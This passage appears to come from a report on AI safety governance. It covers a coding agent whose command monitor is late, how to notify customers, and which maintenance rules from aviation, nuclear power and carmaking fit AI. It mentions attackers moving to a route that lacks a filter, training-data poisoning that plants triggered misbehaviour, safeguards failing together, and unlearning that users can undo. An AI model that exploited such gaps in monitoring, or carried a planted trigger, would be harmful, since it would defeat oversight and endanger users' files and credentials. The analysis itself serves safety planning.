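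Confidential notice also doesn't help customers, who need to know enough to protect themselves. The company can usually tell them enough without explaining how an attack works. In the Commission's view, a manufacturer can leave technical details out of its notices to users if those details would make further attacks easier. The advice itself may still help attackers, since an instruction to close a particular network port shows them which port to try. In that case the company can recommend a broader precaution, such as disconnecting the device.

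Security researchers set a deadline for makers to fix a flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days and then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it also began naming the maker and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. When the team started in 2014, some makers took more than six months to fix a flaw. By 2020 Google reported that makers fixed about 98% of flaws within the deadline, though attitudes to security had also changed during that time.

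For the coding agent, a 90-day deadline starting on July 1 would fall on September 29, a day before the monitor is ready. But Project Zero's deadline works partly because an outsider controls the publication date, so the maker can't keep moving it. A company that sets its own date should give that date to the regulator or an outside auditor at the start, so that it has to explain any postponement.

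### What a delay notice should contain

In a notice about a late AI safeguard, the company should explain what is missing, who is exposed, what is replacing the safeguard for now, what users should do, when it expects to finish, and when it will write again. The timing of the next notice is easy to omit. Carmakers promise in their interim notices to send a second letter once the repair is ready, and some owners of cars with Takata airbags waited years for that letter.

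Here is what the coding agent's company might send on July 1:

> The monitor meant to block our coding agent's dangerous commands was due today but isn't ready. Until it is, the agent could delete your files or read your passwords without permission. This affects every customer. Our staff check the riskiest commands but will miss some. We recommend backing up your files and removing stored passwords from computers the agent uses. We expect the monitor by October 31. If it isn't working by August 23, we'll switch off the riskiest commands. We'll write again by July 31, even if nothing has changed.

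October 31 is a better date to give customers than the end of August, because the engineers have only an even chance of finishing by the end of August, and missing that date would give customers less reason to believe the next one. With approvals in place, the risk budget runs out on August 23, which is day 84. Customers need that date too, because some will have to find another way to do the work.

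Customers who think the problem is solved won't back up their files, so the notice says that reviewers will miss some commands. It doesn't say which commands the reviewers see or how many they miss. An attacker could use those details, so they belong in a confidential report to the regulator.

Some customers are in much more danger than others. If a few let the agent work overnight on live databases, the company should phone them rather than rely on email, and perhaps switch off the risky commands for them immediately. Jones warns in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the engineers who write such notices are often the same people trying to fix the problem. The company can spare them most of the writing during the repair by drafting the notice before release, when it writes the mitigation record, and leaving only the dates to fill in.

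When the monitor passes its test, the company should write to customers again, because some will still be running the agent on separate computers or checking every command by hand and need to know that they can stop. If the monitor finds signs in the old logs that the agent read a customer's passwords, the company should tell that customer immediately and advise changing them.

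## Where maintenance rules from other industries fit AI and where they do not

The coding agent's company borrowed a 120-day limit from aviation and a 3-day limit from CISA. Understanding why such limits work in their original fields helps us judge whether they make sense for an AI system.

An airline can fly for ten days with a broken landing light because of how well the aircraft is understood and regulated, and the exact number of days matters little. The aircraft has an approved design, so everyone can tell that something is missing from it. Engineers know what the light does, so they know it isn't needed in daylight. They also know from long service how often such parts fail, and a broken light doesn't make the brakes more likely to fail. The FAA, which earns nothing from the flight, approved the conditions for flying without the light in advance. If the light isn't repaired in time,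 the airline can ground the aircraft.

### An approved design with known functions

The FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use this policy to argue that nobody can judge a component's safety apart from its surroundings.

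For the coding agent, an approved design would be a written list of the model version, its standing instructions, its tools, its safeguards and every route on which each safeguard runs. The company can write this list itself but faces little outside pressure to do so. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) searched nine regulated sectors for rules on what an AI system's governing instructions must contain before release, comparable to aviation's rules for certified software, and found none.

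A company that sells a finished product can find hazards more easily than the developer of a general model. The coding agent's company, for example, knows that its agent runs commands on customers' computers and can work out what might go wrong there. The developer of a general model often doesn't know where people will use it, so Bloomfield and Rushby would leave much of the search for hazards to the businesses that build on the model.

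It is harder to know what each part of an AI system does than what each part of an aircraft does. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, aircraft engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what it must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and put the whole argument together. Bloomfield and Rushby find no modern aircraft accident that resulted from a failure of verification. The mistakes came in earlier steps, as with the 737 MAX, where the requirements didn't address the danger of a single faulty sensor. This is why *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) can report that no commercial crash has resulted from a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard, despite the two 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS.

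Verification is much weaker for a trained model because nobody wrote down how it works. Aviation has the same problem with its own neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that no single certification method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore favour trusting the model as little as possible and relying on simpler guards around it. A sandbox that blocks certain folders is one such guard, and a maintenance rule can treat it much like a landing light. Training that makes the model more careful is different, because nobody can list the situations in which it will work. The action monitor falls between the two, because it is outside the model but probably needs its own language model to recognise a dangerous command.

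### Failure rates and independent failures

Many people died while the aviation industry was learning its failure rates. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* reports that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began.

The coding agent's assessors estimate one serious incident per 50 million unmonitored commands. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, they would need about 150 million commands without an incident. At June's level of use, that would take twelve and a half years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. Aircraft makers can't test for such rare failures either, so they also rely on understanding how their systems work.

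Smaller failures are much easier to measure than rare disasters. A developer can plant a few hundred commands and measure within days how often the monitor misses one. A rule borrowed from another industry can work now if it requires only this kind of failure rate, but will depend on guesses for years if it requires the rate of rare disasters.

AI safeguards can all fail from the same cause, as a nuclear plant's duplicate pumps can. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 1 time in 10 if they always coincide. Most real systems are somewhere in between. If one cause defeats all ten safeguards 1 time in 100, they fail together about 1 time in 100, and adding an eleventh with the same weakness won't lower that rate.

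Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical, so it can't supply a rate for a risk calculation. A telecoms engineer quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) suggested that separate AI systems should produce the code and the guardrails, much as companies avoid having developers test their own work. That should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that showing how much is very hard. In the meantime, an AI company can follow the nuclear practice of allowing for a shared cause of failure until it has ruled one out.

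### Outside approval and the ability to stop

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the FAA sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents in aviation. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own limits. Hiring an auditor only partly solves this problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

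Aviation's arrangement has flaws too. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to defer the 737 MAX's cockpit alert, though the FAA could still ground the fleet. The EU's AI Office can now order a model off the market, but it doesn't approve in advance which safeguards may be missing and for how long.

Taking a model out of service is technically easy when it runs on the developer's own servers. The obstacles are lost revenue and customers who depend on the system, which airlines also face when they ground an aircraft. The comparison fails for a model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can shut down all the copies.

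### What makes a gap more dangerous in AI

Broken de-icing equipment doesn't make an aircraft more likely to meet ice, but attackers look for missing safeguards in AI systems. Suppose the malware filter is missing on a route that carries 2% of requests. If malicious requests were spread evenly, 2% of them would go unfiltered. If attackers find out and half of them switch to that route, about half of malicious requests will go unfiltered, while the overall traffic figures barely change.

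Attackers can also create a fault. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data caused it to misbehave in response to particular prompts. An inspector who doesn't know those prompts could easily miss the fault.

A worn part usually fails on one aircraft, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a database this month. If the losses are independent, the company should expect about one, and the chance of six or more is below 1 in 1,000. If every loss depends on the same trick, the average is still one, but either no customers lose a database or all 1,000 do. A risk budget based on expected incidents is the same in both cases, so the company also needs a limit on how many customers one flaw could affect.

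A landing light may therefore be the wrong comparison for the late monitor. A minimum equipment list deals with one aircraft that has departed from a sound design. A monitor that is missing for every customer is closer to the 737 MAX's missing alert, a defect Boeing repeated in one aircraft after another. A regulator needs to consider the whole fleet for faults like that.

Unlike an aircraft awaiting repair, an AI agent can also gain abilities that make a missing safeguard more important, if the company gives it a new tool or upgrades its model. Dung and Mai include sudden gains in capability among the conditions that could defeat several safeguards at once. Any time limit borrowed from maintenance rules should therefore end early when the company makes such a change.

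Finally, an airline can order a landing light, but some planned AI mitigations are research projects. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous abilities. These methods work in most situations, but determined users can undo them. Removing dangerous material from the training data may work for complex scientific knowledge, but seems to work less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

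Suppose a company promises a model that can't be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, but the method it plans to use has a 1 in 4 chance of never working. If the method never works, no extension will be long enough. The company should therefore judge the release as if the method didn't exist until the method passes a test. It can still set a date for deciding whether to keep waiting.

### What makes a gap easier to manage

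Replacing Takata's airbags took years, partly because a mechanic had to work on every car. If the coding agent's monitor runs on the company's servers, every customer can have it within hours after it is finished. Fast delivery doesn't help the engineers build the monitor any sooner, and it can spread a mistake just as quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Releasing an update in stages limits such damage.

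An AI company can search its logs for harm that occurred while a mitigation was delayed, whereas a broken landing light leaves no record of when a pilot needed it. Searching logs works less well when other businesses build products on a model, because the developer may see the requests but not what happened afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies inconsistently collect data on how people use such products, and that privacy concerns remain unresolved.

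Restrictions on AI can be much narrower than those in aviation. The coding agent's company can switch off file deletion for customers with live databases and leave it on for those working on test copies. Because this costs far less than grounding an aircraft, an AI company has less excuse for a long deadline.

A company can often return to an earlier version quickly too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Going back wouldn't give the coding agent a monitor, though, because no earlier version had one.

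### The dispute over borrowing

Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method behind it. In older industries, engineers start the safety argument during design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly argue, at the time of release, that tests found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues respond that aircraft are safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout development, not simply because the aircraft don't crash in tests.

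This criticism matters for late mitigations because, if a safety argument ends at release, nobody has a reason to revisit it when a promised monitor doesn't arrive. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs and named risk owners, both of which a company could introduce quickly. They also describe the British principle that a company should keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that principle, the coding agent's company should have started copying files on July 1 even if approvals alone had kept it within its risk budget, because copies are cheap.

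They concede that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not work well for AI, and that AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their requirements. They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, and that safety engineers have long criticised safety cases written merely to justify a decision already made. That seems right in principle, but a company under pressure to release a product will be tempted to write that kind of safety case.

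Khlaaf and West (2025) make the complaint more harshly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering while lowering its standards. They argue that elected institutions, not technologists, should decide how much risk is tolerable, and they want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the limits that already apply there. Their case is persuasive for a model that helps run a power station, because limits already exist and the danger is the same whatever the technology. It gives less guidance for a general coding agent, because society has not agreed on a limit for it.

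The sceptics' best argument is that other industries' methods of calculating risk do not yet work for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that nuclear and aerospace methods work because engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. A model can also fail in ways that hide the error.

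*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes keeping the nuclear industry's systematic search for hazards and widening it to cover harm to society. Jackson and colleagues describe one such adaptation that sorts risks into broad bands, with the assumptions written down, instead of calculating exact probabilities from past failures. Bands would be enough to decide which late mitigation to work on first, but probably not to decide whether a system can run for 21 days or 30.

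The best-known comparison is between AI and nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. But domestic safety regulation is only one of the review's four subject areas, and the others deal largely with weapons, rivalry between states and treaties. An objection to copying arms control has little bearing on whether an AI company should set a deadline for a missing monitor.

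Borrowing other industries' ways of reporting and sharing problems has more support. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most informative about incident reporting and endorses separating reports from legal liability. It also agrees with an earlier study that no past technology provides a complete template. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from safety groups that aviation and nuclear companies set up themselves, and think similar groups could help with AI. Such a group could pool its members' records of late mitigations, which would give them better estimates of how long delays last than any company could make alone.

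Separating procedures from numbers reduces much of the disagreement. A company can name a risk owner or switch off a function on a set date without knowing failure rates, but it needs those rates to justify a particular number of days. The table sorts the borrowed rules on that basis.

| Group | Borrowed rule | Change needed, or what someone must build first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Set conditions for a missing safeguard before release (aviation) | None | The company needs only a list of its safeguards |
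| Usable now | Let someone outside production refuse a delay (offshore) | None | This needs no failure data |
| Usable now | Shorten the deadline once attackers use a flaw (CISA) | None | The rule already allows for attackers |
| Usable now | Assess overlapping gaps together (nuclear) | None | Even rough estimates show that gaps can compound |
| Usable now | Warn customers before the repair is ready (cars and medical devices) | None | Customers can take precautions at once |
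| Usable with a change | Fixed repair periods (aviation) | End the period early after a new tool or model upgrade | The agent's abilities can change overnight |
| Usable with a change | A limit on added risk (nuclear) | Also limit how many customers one flaw can affect | An average hides the chance that every copy fails together |
| Usable with a change | A first extension that the operator grants itself (aviation) | Require approval from someone who doesn't answer for revenue | No regulator is watching for abuse |
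| Usable with a change | A human watch in place of a barrier (nuclear) | Test the reviewers with planted commands | Tired reviewers approve dangerous commands |
| Usable with a change | A defect report within five working days (cars) | Start counting from the mitigation's due date | A company could otherwise postpone deciding that it has a defect |
| Not usable yet | Time limits recalculated from current risk (nuclear) | Reliable rates of rare, serious harm | An error in the rate could allow a dangerously long gap |
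| Not usable yet | An official master list of permitted gaps (aviation) | A regulator with the expertise and authority to approve one | Companies would otherwise approve their own exceptions |
| Not usable yet | Precise credit for backup equipment (nuclear) | Measurements of how often AI safeguards fail together | A shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit |
| Not usable yet | A repair date for a safeguard still in research (aviation) | A method that works in tests | Nobody can schedule a discovery |
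| Not usable yet | A recall of every copy (cars) | A way to update or disable downloaded models | The developer doesn't control those copies |
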